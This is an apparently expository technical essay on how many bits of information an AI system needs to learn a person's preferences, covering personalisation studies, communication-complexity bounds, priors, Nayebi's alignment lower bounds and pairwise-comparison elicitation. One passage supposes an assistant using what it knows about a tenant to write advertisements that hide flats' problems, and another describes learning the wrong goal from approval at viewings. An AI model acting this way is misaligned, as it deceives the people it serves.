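| Chen and colleagues | Summaries, labels set by length | 10 | 91.6% | 55.4% |
| Bose and colleagues | AI answers, simulated users | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| Bose and colleagues | Summaries, real annotators | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
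| Bose and colleagues | AI answers, PRISM participants | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Five benchmark categories | 5 per category | 90.0% | 71.4% |

Accuracy exceeds 90% only when the researchers or a benchmark defined the preferences. With real people's preferences, it is around 70%, and personalisation adds 2 to 10 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about people than their title suggests. Their "new users" are benchmark categories such as humour and scientific rigour. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair flips the sign of the difference between them but doesn't change the pair's contribution to the variance. Apart from a correction for the average, the principal components would be the same if every rater had chosen the opposite answer. So the components describe how answers differ, which is the feature half of the product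 in reverse water-filling, not how people differ. Consistent with this, a control in the same paper that replaced the principal components with 100 random directions still reached 84.8% accuracy on the smaller model. Most of the gain over the shared model therefore came from having any 100 directions to reweight.

### What the 2026 work adds

The closest thing to a replication weakens the PRISM result. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, reran the earlier methods on a smaller language model. For new PRISM users, LoRe reached 59.7% and PAL 60.8%, while a single shared model reached 60.2%, so the ten-point advantage disappeared. On the most varied simulated users, all three earlier methods did worse than the shared model. The rerun isn't a strict replication, because it retrained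 the whole language model, which Bose and colleagues had kept fixed. Lee and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which reached 61.6% on PRISM and 95.1% on the simulated users. So low-dimensional structure is easy to exploit in simulated users who were built to have it, but has so far been hard to exploit using a few answers from real people.

Other recent papers start from a small number of dimensions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes that preferences are low-dimensional, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) restricts its inferences to a few readable dimensions, which a language model condenses from the reasons people give. *SpeechCritic* (2026) tests a list of five qualities of synthetic speech and finds that raters' votes on these qualities predict their overall choice 92.1% of the time, though it doesn't claim the list is exhaustive.

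Experiments like these can also be expected to find few dimensions, however many people's preferences actually have. Four choices between two answers carry at most four bits. In the example with 1,000 unequal weights, the best use of four bits is to learn the first four weights roughly and ignore the other 996. A researcher with only four bits would correctly find that extra dimensions don't help, even though the preference has 1,000 dimensions.

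The difference is also hard to see at rough accuracy. Reaching a squared error of 10% takes 17 bits with ten equal dimensions and 14 with the 1,000 unequal ones, while reaching 1% takes 33 and 160. Telling the two apart would require a study that collects many answers from each person and measures how fast the error falls as the answers accumulate. Shenfeld and colleagues name a large dataset with overlapping ratings as an important goal for future work.

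### Does value learning need a bottleneck?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, argues that human values are learnable only because they are low-dimensional. On this account, evolution had to steer behaviour through a few narrow channels in the brain so that small genetic changes could have local effects. What people want would then be a compressed signal, and lossy compression would explain its inconsistencies, which many writers see as an obstacle to alignment.

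The numerical part of the argument uses a theorem of Abbeel and Ng about a system that learns by watching an expert. If the expert's goals are a weighted sum of k features, it suffices to watch

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε is the permitted shortfall in performance, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps, 1,000 features give 21 billion demonstrations and 10 features give 120 million. The essay concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

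The theorem doesn't support that conclusion because it gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. Most of the 21 billion comes from the accuracy and the horizon, which contribute a factor of a million whatever k is. The theorem also concerns a learner that only watches and asks no questions. By comparison, the minimum for a match of 0.9 in 1,000 dimensions is about 1,200 bits. The argument is still right that fewer dimensions make learning easier, but its claim that high-dimensional values would be close to unlearnable doesn't hold up.

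The essay proposes a test: plot how well a model predicts people's value judgements against the number of comparisons it has been given. If preferences have about ten dimensions, the curve should bend at around 150 comparisons. A bend would be informative but not conclusive, because a long tail of small dimensions would also produce one.

The evidence it cites includes the components found by Luo and colleagues. Commenters add the finding that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, often through a single direction in its internal representations. Another commenter objects that such a direction is a short description only because the model already knows what goodness is. A model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The reply is that the model's whole knowledge fits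 into about 8 gigabytes, which caps the length of the explanation, though at some 50 million times more than 1,200 bits. In LoRe, similarly, a new user supplies only a few weights, but each shared rule consists of 4,096 numbers on top of a large trained network. A low dimension count therefore measures only the information still needed once the trained model and any shared rules are in place.

A related objection is that these methods can leave out or understate what all people share. Principal component analysis of differences between raters first removes the average rater, so a value that everybody holds equally disappears. Factorisation without that step keeps the shared part but can count it as one component, however intricate it is. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, for example, the single shared model counts as one dimension but is a network with 600 million parameters. Leaving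 the shared part out of the count is correct for an assistant that already has it right, but it may be most of what a designer starting from nothing has to specify.

Rare but serious concerns are another problem, because they contribute little variance. Suppose one tenant in a hundred has a severe mould allergy, one flat in a hundred has mould, and mould matters ten times as much to an allergic tenant as a typical change in an ordinary feature. Ignoring the allergy then adds only about 1% as much squared error as ignoring an ordinary feature, so reverse water-filling drops it at most error tolerances. Yet learning whether a tenant has the allergy would take only 0.08 bits on average. The problem arises because the penalty averages over cases, and it gets worse if a system searches hard for cheap flats and those tend to have mould.

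Finally, each dataset covers a narrow range of situations. Chen and colleagues point out that raters for existing datasets followed strict rubrics on what to value, which probably hides some of their differences. A component can even change direction between datasets. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites an analysis in which Reddit users prefer informal answers and PRISM participants dislike them.

The count also varies by subject. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analyses human answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. One ranking, which favours the vulnerable, accounts for 59% of the comparisons, and another, which favours people of high status, accounts for 26%. Of the language models in the study, Gemma 4 31B came closest to following a single ranking on these dilemmas, but its effective number of rankings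 on jokes was 3.12, the second highest. If every subject has about five dimensions of its own, a person with opinions on 200 subjects would have 1,000 dimensions. Overlap between subjects would lower that total, but nobody has measured how much they overlap.

### When the parts don't add up

All of this assumes that the value of an option is a sum over its features. Suppose the tenant has found her flat and asks the assistant to furnish it from a list of m items. A desk and a chair are worth more together than apart, while a second sofa is worth less than the first. If items can interact in any way, specifying her preferences takes a separate value for every combination of items except the empty one, or 2^m − 1 numbers. This is 1,023 for 10 items and more than a billion for 30.

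Restricting which items can interact quickly reduces the number. If only pairs interact, preferences over 30 items can be described with 465 numbers, one for each item and one for each pair. But under reverse water-filling, the assistant can't always ignore small interactions, because there can be so many of them. Suppose each item is as likely to be in the flat as not, each item's own effect has a variance of 1, and each of the 435 pairs adds an effect with a variance of only 0.01. Without the pairs, reducing the squared error to 10% of the variance takes 50 bits. With them it takes 201, because the pairs together account for more than 10% of the variance and the assistant has to learn a little about each one.

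Nisan and Segal proved the best-known limit for the unrestricted case in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006). Two people who each know only their own values want to divide a set of items so that the total value is as high as possible. In the worst case, they must exchange at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items, which is 252 bits for 10 items and 155 million for 30.

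In the hard cases, the first person values any bundle of fewer than half the items at 0 and any bundle of more than half at 1. Each bundle of exactly half is worth either 0 or 1 to them, in an arbitrary pattern. The second person values a bundle at 1 minus the first person's value for the remaining items, so every division of the items has a total value of 1.

Suppose that two different patterns, each with its matching partner, led to the same conversation. Swapping the partners would also lead to that conversation, because each person reacts only to their own values and to what the other has said. All four pairs would then end with the same division. But in at least one of the swapped pairs a total of 2 is possible, and any division that achieves it gives 0 in the other swapped pair, where 1 was possible. Each pattern must therefore lead to a different conversation, and the number of patterns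 is 2 to the power of the number of half-bundles.

The theorem assumes that any pattern of values can occur, that the procedure must succeed in the worst case, and that each side holds complicated information the other lacks. Nisan and Segal also showed that even a procedure that settles for less than the best division needs exponential communication if it must guarantee a larger share of the possible value than selling all the items as a single lot would.

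The third assumption often fails for a person and her assistant. If she can have any combination of the 30 items, she can name her favourite in 30 bits, without revealing what any other combination is worth to her. If each item has its own price, the assistant can send her the 30 prices before she chooses. The exponential bound applies when the assistant's information is as irregular as her preferences, for example when the shop offers a different discount on every combination.

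## How much can an AI system know before anyone is asked?

An AI system with a good prior may need fewer than ten bits from a person, where a system without one would need over a thousand. The earlier figures for 15 and 1,000 dimensions assumed that the assistant began by treating every direction as equally likely, but few real systems start with so little information. A language model has processed much of what people have written about what they want, and a shop has records of its other customers. How much these sources reduce the information needed from each person matters to anyone who builds a shopping assistant, and it is central to an old argument over whether human values are too complex to specify at all.

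### What a prior saves and what a wrong one costs

If the assistant initially assigns probability q to the tenant's true type, identifying that type takes log₂(1/q) bits, one for each time the probability must double to reach 1. That is about 10 bits if q is 1 in 1,000 and about 20 bits if q is 1 in a million.

Across many tenants, what matters is how well the assistant's prior q fits the real frequencies p. The average cost is

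Σ p log₂(1/q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q).

The entropy H(p) comes from real variety among tenants, and no prior can remove it. The KL divergence D(p ‖ q) is the extra information needed, on average, because the assistant's prior q differs from the true distribution p.

In a hypothetical city, each of the four features of a flat matters a lot to 90% of tenants, independently of the others. The table compares four assistants that differ only in the probability they assign to a feature mattering a lot.

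| Assistant's probability | Average bits per tenant |
|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 1.9 |
| 99% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 12.0 |

Overconfidence in the right direction is still better than ignorance here, but confidence in the wrong direction requires three times as many bits as ignorance. Compared with ignorance, a good prior can save at most 4 bits on any one tenant, because the number of bits needed can't fall below zero, while a bad prior can add any number of bits. If the assistant gives a type zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero no matter how many answers the assistant receives.

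A wrong prior takes longer to correct when answers are unreliable. Suppose noise matters a lot to the tenant, her answers are right nine times in ten, and her errors are independent. Each answer shifts the odds by a factor of nine. An assistant that starts undecided needs 5 answers on average to become 99.9% sure that noise matters a lot to her. If it starts 99.9% sure of the opposite, it needs an average of 5 answers to think this more likely than not, and 8.75 in total to become 99.9% sure.

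The same calculation works for continuous weights. With 1,000 weights of equal variance, cutting the squared error to 10% of that variance took 1,661 bits when the assistant knew only the average tenant's weights. If the tenant's past rentals let it predict half of the variance in each weight, it needs 1,161 bits to reach the same error. If they predict 80%, it needs 500 bits, and if they predict 90%, it needs none.

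### Are human values too complex to specify?

Alignment researchers ask a larger version of this question: how much must a designer tell a powerful machine about human values before it is safe to let the machine act on them? Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, has long argued that the designer must tell it a great deal. He holds that human values are complex, meaning that no short program computes them, and fragile, meaning that a specification with a small part missing could lead to a future that people would find almost worthless. He compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

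The usual measure of complexity in this debate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The size of the human genome roughly limits how complex the inborn part of human values can be. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible letters, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of it probably doesn't affect what people want, so the relevant part could be ten or a hundred times smaller.

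Some researchers take this to mean that the mechanisms that generate human values are simple, even if the values are not. They think genes supply a modest set of mechanisms, comparable in size to tens or hundreds of crude face detectors, that turn a lifetime of experience into values. On this view, an AI system with the same mechanisms and similar experience could reconstruct the values, with errors no larger than the ordinary differences between people.

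The main objection is that the genome leaves out most of what shapes a person. Stone Age and modern people have nearly the same genes but very different values, so much of the difference must come from culture and circumstances. It is also hard to tell which genes are relevant. Even a gene with no obvious connection to ethics, such as one that builds the thyroid, may matter, because thyroid disorders change people's moods, and moods affect what people say they want.

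Defenders of the genome figure reply that the machine will operate in the same world as the people it serves, so nobody has to describe that world to it. This is a good reply if the machine can already infer values from genes and surroundings. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a designer needs a description the system can actually use, and the only known way to derive values from the genome alone is to simulate growing human beings, perhaps whole societies of them.

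Textbooks offer a rough way to estimate how much a system would need to know about people in advance. A zookeeper can keep an animal of another species alive and fairly healthy after reading perhaps twenty long books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, or about 100 megabytes. A hundred long books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology, would come to between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte. These figures are guesses, and the lowest and highest differ by a factor of ten thousand. The lowest would also provide only a low standard of care, but people, unlike zoo animals, can explain what is wrong, so a system that listened could start with a rough understanding and improve it.

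Whether a rough version is safe depends on how the remaining candidates differ. An approximation that is 10 bits short leaves 1,024 equally likely candidates. If the target is a phone number, these candidates belong to unrelated people. Candidate preference vectors, however, can all be close to one another. In 15 dimensions, the 16 to 18 bits that give a match of 0.9 leave infinitely many candidates, but most of them are fairly similar. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore assumes that values are coded like phone numbers, with every digit equally vital.

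Expert knowledge is rarely like that. Good parents and doctors get many minor things wrong, and textbooks usually cover the few fatal mistakes first. But a doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a medical textbook and believes that strychnine cures colds is still dangerous. So even on the optimistic view, somebody has to make sure that the information the system receives includes the essentials, and a powerful optimiser may turn small errors into large ones.

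### What matters is the information still missing

The textbook estimates count only the information a designer has to add, because they assume a reader that already understands language and has access to other sources. On this view, the total complexity of human values matters less than how much more information is needed to describe them, given what the system already has.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into something they can measure. They define the complexity of a task, C(T), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. C(T | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a trained model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference,

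C(T) − C(T | θ).

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers build short programs and measure their length, which gives upper limits on C(T | θ). A program's length includes any compressed training examples, extra weights or compressed prompt it contains, but not the Python libraries it calls. The experiments covered mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with language models of 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, gave strong performance on some of these tasks. At two bytes per weight, the smallest model is about 40,000 times that size.

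This is good evidence that relative description length can be tiny for a task that would otherwise take a very long program, but it is weaker evidence about human values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research. Their definition also needs a scoring function to determine when a program is good enough, such as one that gives 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. For human values, the scoring function is what the designer is trying to specify.

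### Enough bits, or bits about the right thing?

A model can represent human values in great detail without acting on them. An assistant that can predict every complaint a tenant would make about a flat could use those predictions to find her a better one, or to write advertisements that hide problems such as noise. Her satisfaction still has to be selected as the goal, which alignment researchers call the pointing problem.

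Naming one concept in a model that contains a million distinct concepts takes only about 20 bits, but several concepts may fit the available evidence almost equally well. Suppose an assistant is helping a renter, and the two candidate goals are "flats she will be glad to have rented" and "flats she will approve of at the viewing". Choosing between them takes one bit. But if they agree on 99 flats out of 100, a truthful verdict on a random flat distinguishes them only one time in a hundred, so it provides 0.01 bits on average. If the assistant learns from what she says at viewings, her answer about a flat where the goals disagree is evidence for the second goal, which is the wrong one, and collecting more answers makes the assistant more confident in it.

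Researchers disagree about whether a lack of information is the main obstacle to alignment. On one account, the central challenge is to get enough bits of information about human values to narrow a vast space of possible systems to the acceptable ones. Critics reply that this information is abundant, since anyone can film a street or download the internet. In their view, the unsolved problem is how to use it to build a system that reliably brings about a chosen result.

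Defenders of the information account reply that the two problems are the same, because a bit by definition halves the set of possibilities. If the footage can't narrow the search, it isn't information about values. Critics object that this changes the meaning of "information". A channel's capacity limits how much can get through, but doesn't guarantee that any of it is useful. Two people who share no language won't understand each other any better over a phone line with more capacity. The defenders concede much of this, agreeing that Shannon's formula measures only the amount of information, not what it is about, and that the hard part is getting bits about human values.

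Part of the disagreement is about information, in a broad sense. Mutual information between footage and values can be large, but extracting it requires a likelihood, meaning the probability that a person with given values would behave as the footage shows. A learner with the wrong likelihood draws wrong conclusions even from good data.

The critics' remaining point concerns installing a goal rather than the information needed to specify it. Knowing the right goal doesn't help if none of the candidate goals can be installed. A shopping assistant computes a dot product, so its designer can insert the learned preference vector and the assistant will rank by it. Nobody has an equally dependable way to insert a goal into a general AI system.

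### A lower bound that grows with the number of objectives

The most explicit argument that alignment takes too many bits comes from Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In this model, N agents, some of them human and some of them AI systems, have to agree about M objectives. An objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to each possible state of the world. The agents have their own beliefs and private knowledge, and they exchange messages until any two of them expect nearly the same value for every objective. "Nearly" means within ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible protocol needs at least a constant times

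M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. The tenant and the assistant each privately know a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. For their estimates of the average to nearly agree, each has to learn the other's number to within roughly ε, and halving ε takes about one more bit in each direction. With M unrelated pairs of numbers, they have to repeat the exchange M times.

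The theorem generously assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, never lie and receive every message intact. Real cases can still be easier than the theorem's bound, although Nayebi argues that they can only be harder. The bound is for the worst case, so it guarantees that at least one hard case exists but doesn't establish how hard typical cases are. The first version, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves the bound with a specially constructed case in which all the agents have the same uniform prior.

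*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (Nayebi, 2025), a plain-language summary, concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable even for ideal agents. Nayebi considers the number of values a more basic obstacle than the number of agents, since people mostly need AI systems to agree with them and not with each other. He recommends choosing small sets of objectives. A coding assistant needs only a few. For a general system, he proposes corrigibility, which means deferring to human correction and not resisting shutdown, and he builds it from five objectives in strict order of priority.

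The formula alone doesn't justify calling the problem "intractable". With 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, M × log₂(1/ε) is about 6,600 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The factor N² and the unstated constant would raise this, but the total grows only in proportion to M, as it did with the number of preference dimensions. It becomes impossibly large only if M is astronomically large, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for each state of the world. If a hundred yes/no facts describe a state, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. The strong conclusion therefore depends on human values being nearly as irregular as a list with one unrelated entry per state. They would be far more regular if they had low effective dimension.

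A stricter version of the theorem bears more directly on priors. Write ν for the distance between the agents' prior beliefs about the states, and D for the number of states per objective. Suppose the agents first work out a common prior by a particular standard procedure, and each bit of a message can change likelihoods only by a limited factor. In the worst case they then need at least a constant times

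M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits.

For 1,000 states, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the term Dν is 100 and the logarithm is 6.6. The agents therefore use nearly all of their communication to reconcile their initial beliefs. If they start with the same prior, ν is zero and Dν disappears.

### Does pretraining avoid the bound?

A commenter on Nayebi's summary suggested that pretraining might offer a way around the result. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Even if human values are large, complex and fragile, a system with the right pointer might be able to deduce almost all of them from that text. People would then have to supply only the pointer after pretraining.

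Nayebi replied that this doesn't avoid the bound. He described a pointer as a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and said that building the index means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bits still have to come from somewhere. The commenter agreed, but answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) holds roughly 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

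Both positions fit into one equation, the chain rule for mutual information:

I(values; text and answers) = I(values; text) + I(values; answers | text).

The left side can't fall below the minimum for the required accuracy, so Nayebi is right that pretraining doesn't reduce the total. The last term measures the burden on people, which is the information they still have to supply after pretraining. It shrinks by one bit for every bit that the text provides. The theorem counts only messages that agents exchange after their priors are in place. An assistant that has an accurate prior after pretraining may not be in one of the hard cases.

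Experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues show the same kind of transfer, with information moving from the program into the model's weights. When a model had only been pretrained, reaching the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training on more specialised data, far shorter programs reached the same performance.

The commenter has a strong case on quantity, since even the highest textbook estimate, a terabyte, is less than 1% of 10¹⁵ bits. But most of those bits are about other things, and text about people in general contains almost nothing about a particular tenant. An assistant can learn from it that most people dislike traffic noise, but not that this tenant grew up above a bus station and sleeps badly without the noise, unless she has written about it herself.

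### Learning the shared part once

Data from other people can reduce how much information a tenant has to supply if everyone's preferences share a structure, as the personalisation experiments on AI answers assumed. Preferences over flats can be written as a table with a row for each tenant and a column for each flat, with each cell holding the flat's value to the tenant. If r underlying traits explain all the values, the table has rank r. Each tenant and each flat then has r coordinates, and each value is the dot product of the tenant's coordinates and the flat's. For 10,000 tenants, 1,000 flats and 5 traits, the table has 10 million cells but is determined by only 54,975 independent numbers, or about 5.5 per tenant.

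Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu (2018), in *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data*, worked out how much data it takes to fill in such a table from rankings alone. In their model, each of d₁ people ranks k randomly chosen items out of d₂. A person picks a favourite with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, then picks the next from what remains, and so on. An efficient algorithm recovers the table when the total number of ranked items, k × d₁, is of the order of

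r × d₁ × log d + r × d₂ × (log d)²,

where d is the average of d₁ and d₂.

Dividing by d₁ gives the amount of data needed from each person. The first term becomes r log d, for learning the person's own coordinates, and the second becomes r(d₂/d₁)(log d)², the person's share of the data needed to learn about the items. Leaving out constant factors, these come to 43 and 37 in the example with 10,000 tenants, and to 66 and 0.9 with a million tenants and the same flats. The first term grows only logarithmically, and that growth may be an artefact of the proof. The lower bound of Oh and colleagues, which covers the case of at least as many items as people, matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors. Their guarantee also gets exponentially worse as preferences become stronger, though in simulations the error rose at most linearly.

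A new user gains the most from an assistant's prior knowledge, because she only has to supply her own position on each trait. If there are six equally important traits, a match of 0.9 takes 6 to 7 bits. An assistant with no prior knowledge would need about 1,200 bits to reach the same match for a preference in 1,000 dimensions.

Those few bits suffice only if her preferences lie within the shared structure. If the traits capture 80% of the squared length of her preference vector, the match can't exceed √0.8, or about 0.89, however many questions she answers about them. To do better, the system has to allow for dimensions for which other people's data provided no evidence. Real tables are also only approximately low-rank. Oh and colleagues show that the error then falls more slowly as data accumulates.

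People in small groups are likely to lose from this, because their groups have too little data to shape the shared traits or to do without them. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) study this problem in *SharedRep-RLHF* for language models that have to serve several groups. An existing method learns a separate scoring model for each group and trains the language model to please the worst-served group. Their method learns K shared traits from everybody's comparisons and represents each group as a mixture of those traits.

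With a separate model for each group, the error bound for a group shrinks like √(d/Nᵤ), where d is the number of features and Nᵤ is the number of comparisons from that group. With shared traits, Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound that shrinks like √(d/N), where N counts the comparisons from all groups. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, this makes the bound ten times smaller. The bound still depends on d rather than the smaller number K, so it doesn't show the full reduction in data that a few shared traits should allow. It also can't hold for every group as stated, because it would give the same guarantee to a group that supplied no comparisons, even though nothing in the data reveals that group's mixture of traits. Pooled data can reveal the shared traits, but the system still needs comparisons from each group or new person to learn their mixture.

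The experiments with simulated groups had mixed results. In one, the models wrote film reviews. Both groups wanted short reviews, and the minority also wanted positive ones. When the minority made up 1% of the data, sharing raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.69, and sharing also raised the score at every larger proportion tested. In the other experiment, the models solved maths problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed step-by-step explanations. Sharing helped the minority when it made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, but at 15% and 20% the minority did better with a model trained only on its own answers.

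## How many comparisons must a person answer?

Learning a preference takes at least as many pairwise comparisons as there are missing bits of information about it, and usually several times more. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people to compare possible outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each person answered about 40 comparisons before the algorithm settled on weights for six goals. With perfectly reliable answers, the theoretical minimum would be between 12 and 19. When the researchers chose questions at random for simulated users, 250 were not enough.

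### What one answer can carry

A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. If the answer is right with probability p, whatever the question, the limit falls to

1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The function h is the entropy of a biased coin. Dividing the bits needed for a match of 0.9 by this limit gives the smallest possible number of answers.

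| How often answers are right | Most bits per answer | Answers for 15 dimensions | Answers for 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 18 | about 1,200 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 33 | about 2,250 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 92 | about 6,350 |

Real procedures need more answers than this minimum. It assumes that every question splits the remaining probability evenly, but an assistant can only ask about pairs of flats, and there may be no pair on the market that splits it evenly. It also assumes that every question is equally easy to get right, but people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

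Repeating questions to correct mistakes is also wasteful. If a tenant who is right 90% of the time answers the same question three times, the majority answer is right 97% of the time and carries 0.82 bits. Answers to three different questions could carry up to 1.59 bits in total.

### Close calls and the Bradley-Terry model

The usual model of these mistakes is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

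P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

If two options have equal utilities, a person picks each one 50% of the time. She picks the better one 75% of the time if the utilities differ by 1.1, and 90% of the time if they differ by 2.2. The two flats in the first example of a preference vector had utilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so the tenant would pick the better one only 55% of the time. If all her weights were ten times larger, she would pick it 88% of the time. Lengthening the preference vector doesn't change her ranking of the flats, but in this model it makes her choices more consistent.

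*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats the Bradley-Terry model as one of a family of models. In these models, a random error shifts an option's utility each time a person judges it, and she picks whichever option then looks better. The model is Bradley-Terry if the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, and Thurstone-Mosteller, the other common choice, if it follows a normal distribution.

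Mistakes of this kind can provide information about a person's weights that reliable answers would not. Suppose the assistant only ever sees comparisons in which one flat is cheaper, brighter, quieter and closer to work than the other. A tenant who makes no mistakes always picks the better flat, and Ge and colleagues prove that no number of such answers reveals her weights. If she makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the assistant can use that rate to infer how much the flats differ in utility, which is information about her weights. But this works only if the model is right about why she makes mistakes. If she is tired or clicks the wrong button, the assistant will draw false conclusions about how much she cares about light.

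### Random questions and chosen questions

With two features, a preference is a direction on a circle. Each comparison draws a line through the centre, and the answer shows which side of the line the preference is on. If the tenant's answers are reliable and the assistant chooses its questions well, each answer halves the arc of possible directions, from 360 degrees to 180, then 90, and down to 0.7 degrees after nine answers.

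If the questions are random, the arc that remains after n answers is 360/(n + 1) degrees on average. Narrowing it to 0.7 degrees takes 511 random questions. Early random questions narrow the arc nearly as well as chosen ones, but once 10 degrees remain, only one random line in 18 passes through the arc. The assistant can already predict the answers to the other 17 questions, so asking them adds no information.

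Ge and colleagues show that the advantage of choosing questions carries over to more features. Their algorithm keeps the set of weight vectors that are consistent with the answers so far. It measures the width of this set along one axis, asks a question that cuts the width roughly in half, and repeats this until the width is small enough. Then it moves on to the next axis. For m features and an error of at most ε, the number of questions is of the order of

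m × log(√m/ε).

This is close to the rate at which the number of bits grows, because each reliable answer rules out a fixed fraction of the remaining possibilities. When the pairs are chosen at random, just predicting all but a fraction ε of the tenant's future choices takes on the order of m/ε answers.

When answers are unreliable, the information grows much more slowly. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, studied a learner that uses Bayes' rule to forecast a series of n observations. The KL divergence from the true distribution of the observations to the learner's forecast is about

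(d/2) log n + c nats,

where d is the number of unknown parameters and c doesn't depend on n. Averaged over the prior, this divergence equals the mutual information between parameters and observations, as *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* points out. The formula therefore also gives the information that n answers provide about a preference.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, explain where the logarithm comes from. With n observations, a learner can usually estimate each of the d parameters to within about 1/√n, so the parameter values it cannot yet tell apart fill a region of volume about n^(−d/2). The logarithm of one over that volume is (d/2) log n.

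With 15 parameters, doubling the number of answers adds about 7.5 bits of information, whether the total goes from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The thousandth answer adds only about 0.01 bits. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) finds the same decline in a simpler model, in which a person has a fixed but unknown probability of approving each item. After n answers about one item, the next adds roughly between 1/(4n) and 1/(2n) nats.

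If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm remains even when an assistant chooses the questions. Lattimore and Hutter extend the formula to observations that differ from one another and depend on earlier ones, as they do when the assistant picks each question based on earlier answers. As long as the options can differ only by a limited amount, well-chosen questions raise the constant c, which can save many questions, but not the rate of growth. The repeated halving in the circle example works only if answers stay reliable however close the two options are.

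Ge and colleagues handle unreliable answers by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer, which can require a very large number of answers under the Bradley-Terry model. With six features and an error of 0.05, the hardest questions their algorithm must settle are ones the person gets right 50.6% of the time. One such answer carries about 0.00009 bits, so a single bit takes at least 11,000 answers. This example is pessimistic because utilities on their scale differ by at most 1, so the person would get even the clearest comparison right only 73% of the time. In practice, an assistant has to avoid such questions and look for pairs the person can judge.

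### One round of elicitation

In Bayesian active elicitation, the assistant holds a posterior over preference vectors. It scores the questions it could ask by their expected information gain, asks the highest-scoring one, updates the posterior with the answer, and repeats.

Suppose the tenant wants a flat that is cheap and bright, but the assistant doesn't know how she weighs one against the other. It considers four preference vectors equally likely, each listing the weight on cheapness and then the weight on light: (0.98, 0.20), (0.83, 0.56), (0.56, 0.83) and (0.20, 0.98). The assistant has three ways to ask her to compare flat A with flat B.

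| Flat A, compared with flat B | Expected information |
|---|---|
| 3 steps cheaper and 3 steps darker | 0.34 bits |
| 0.3 steps cheaper and 0.3 steps darker | 0.006 bits |
| 3 steps cheaper and 3 steps brighter | 0.001 bits |

For the first question, the Bradley-Terry model gives the four types a 91%, 70%, 30% and 9% chance of choosing A. The average is 50%, so the assistant has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. If it knew the tenant's type, its uncertainty would average 0.66 bits, and the difference is the 0.34 bits in the table. The answer to the second question is just as hard for the assistant to predict, but every type is nearly evenly split between the options, with a 44% to 56% chance of choosing A. In the third question, A is better on both features, and every type chooses it at least 97% of the time.

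The tenant answers the assistant's first question by picking B, the brighter flat. The four types had a 9%, 30%, 70% and 91% chance of giving this answer, so their posterior probabilities are 4%, 15%, 35% and 46%, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.66.

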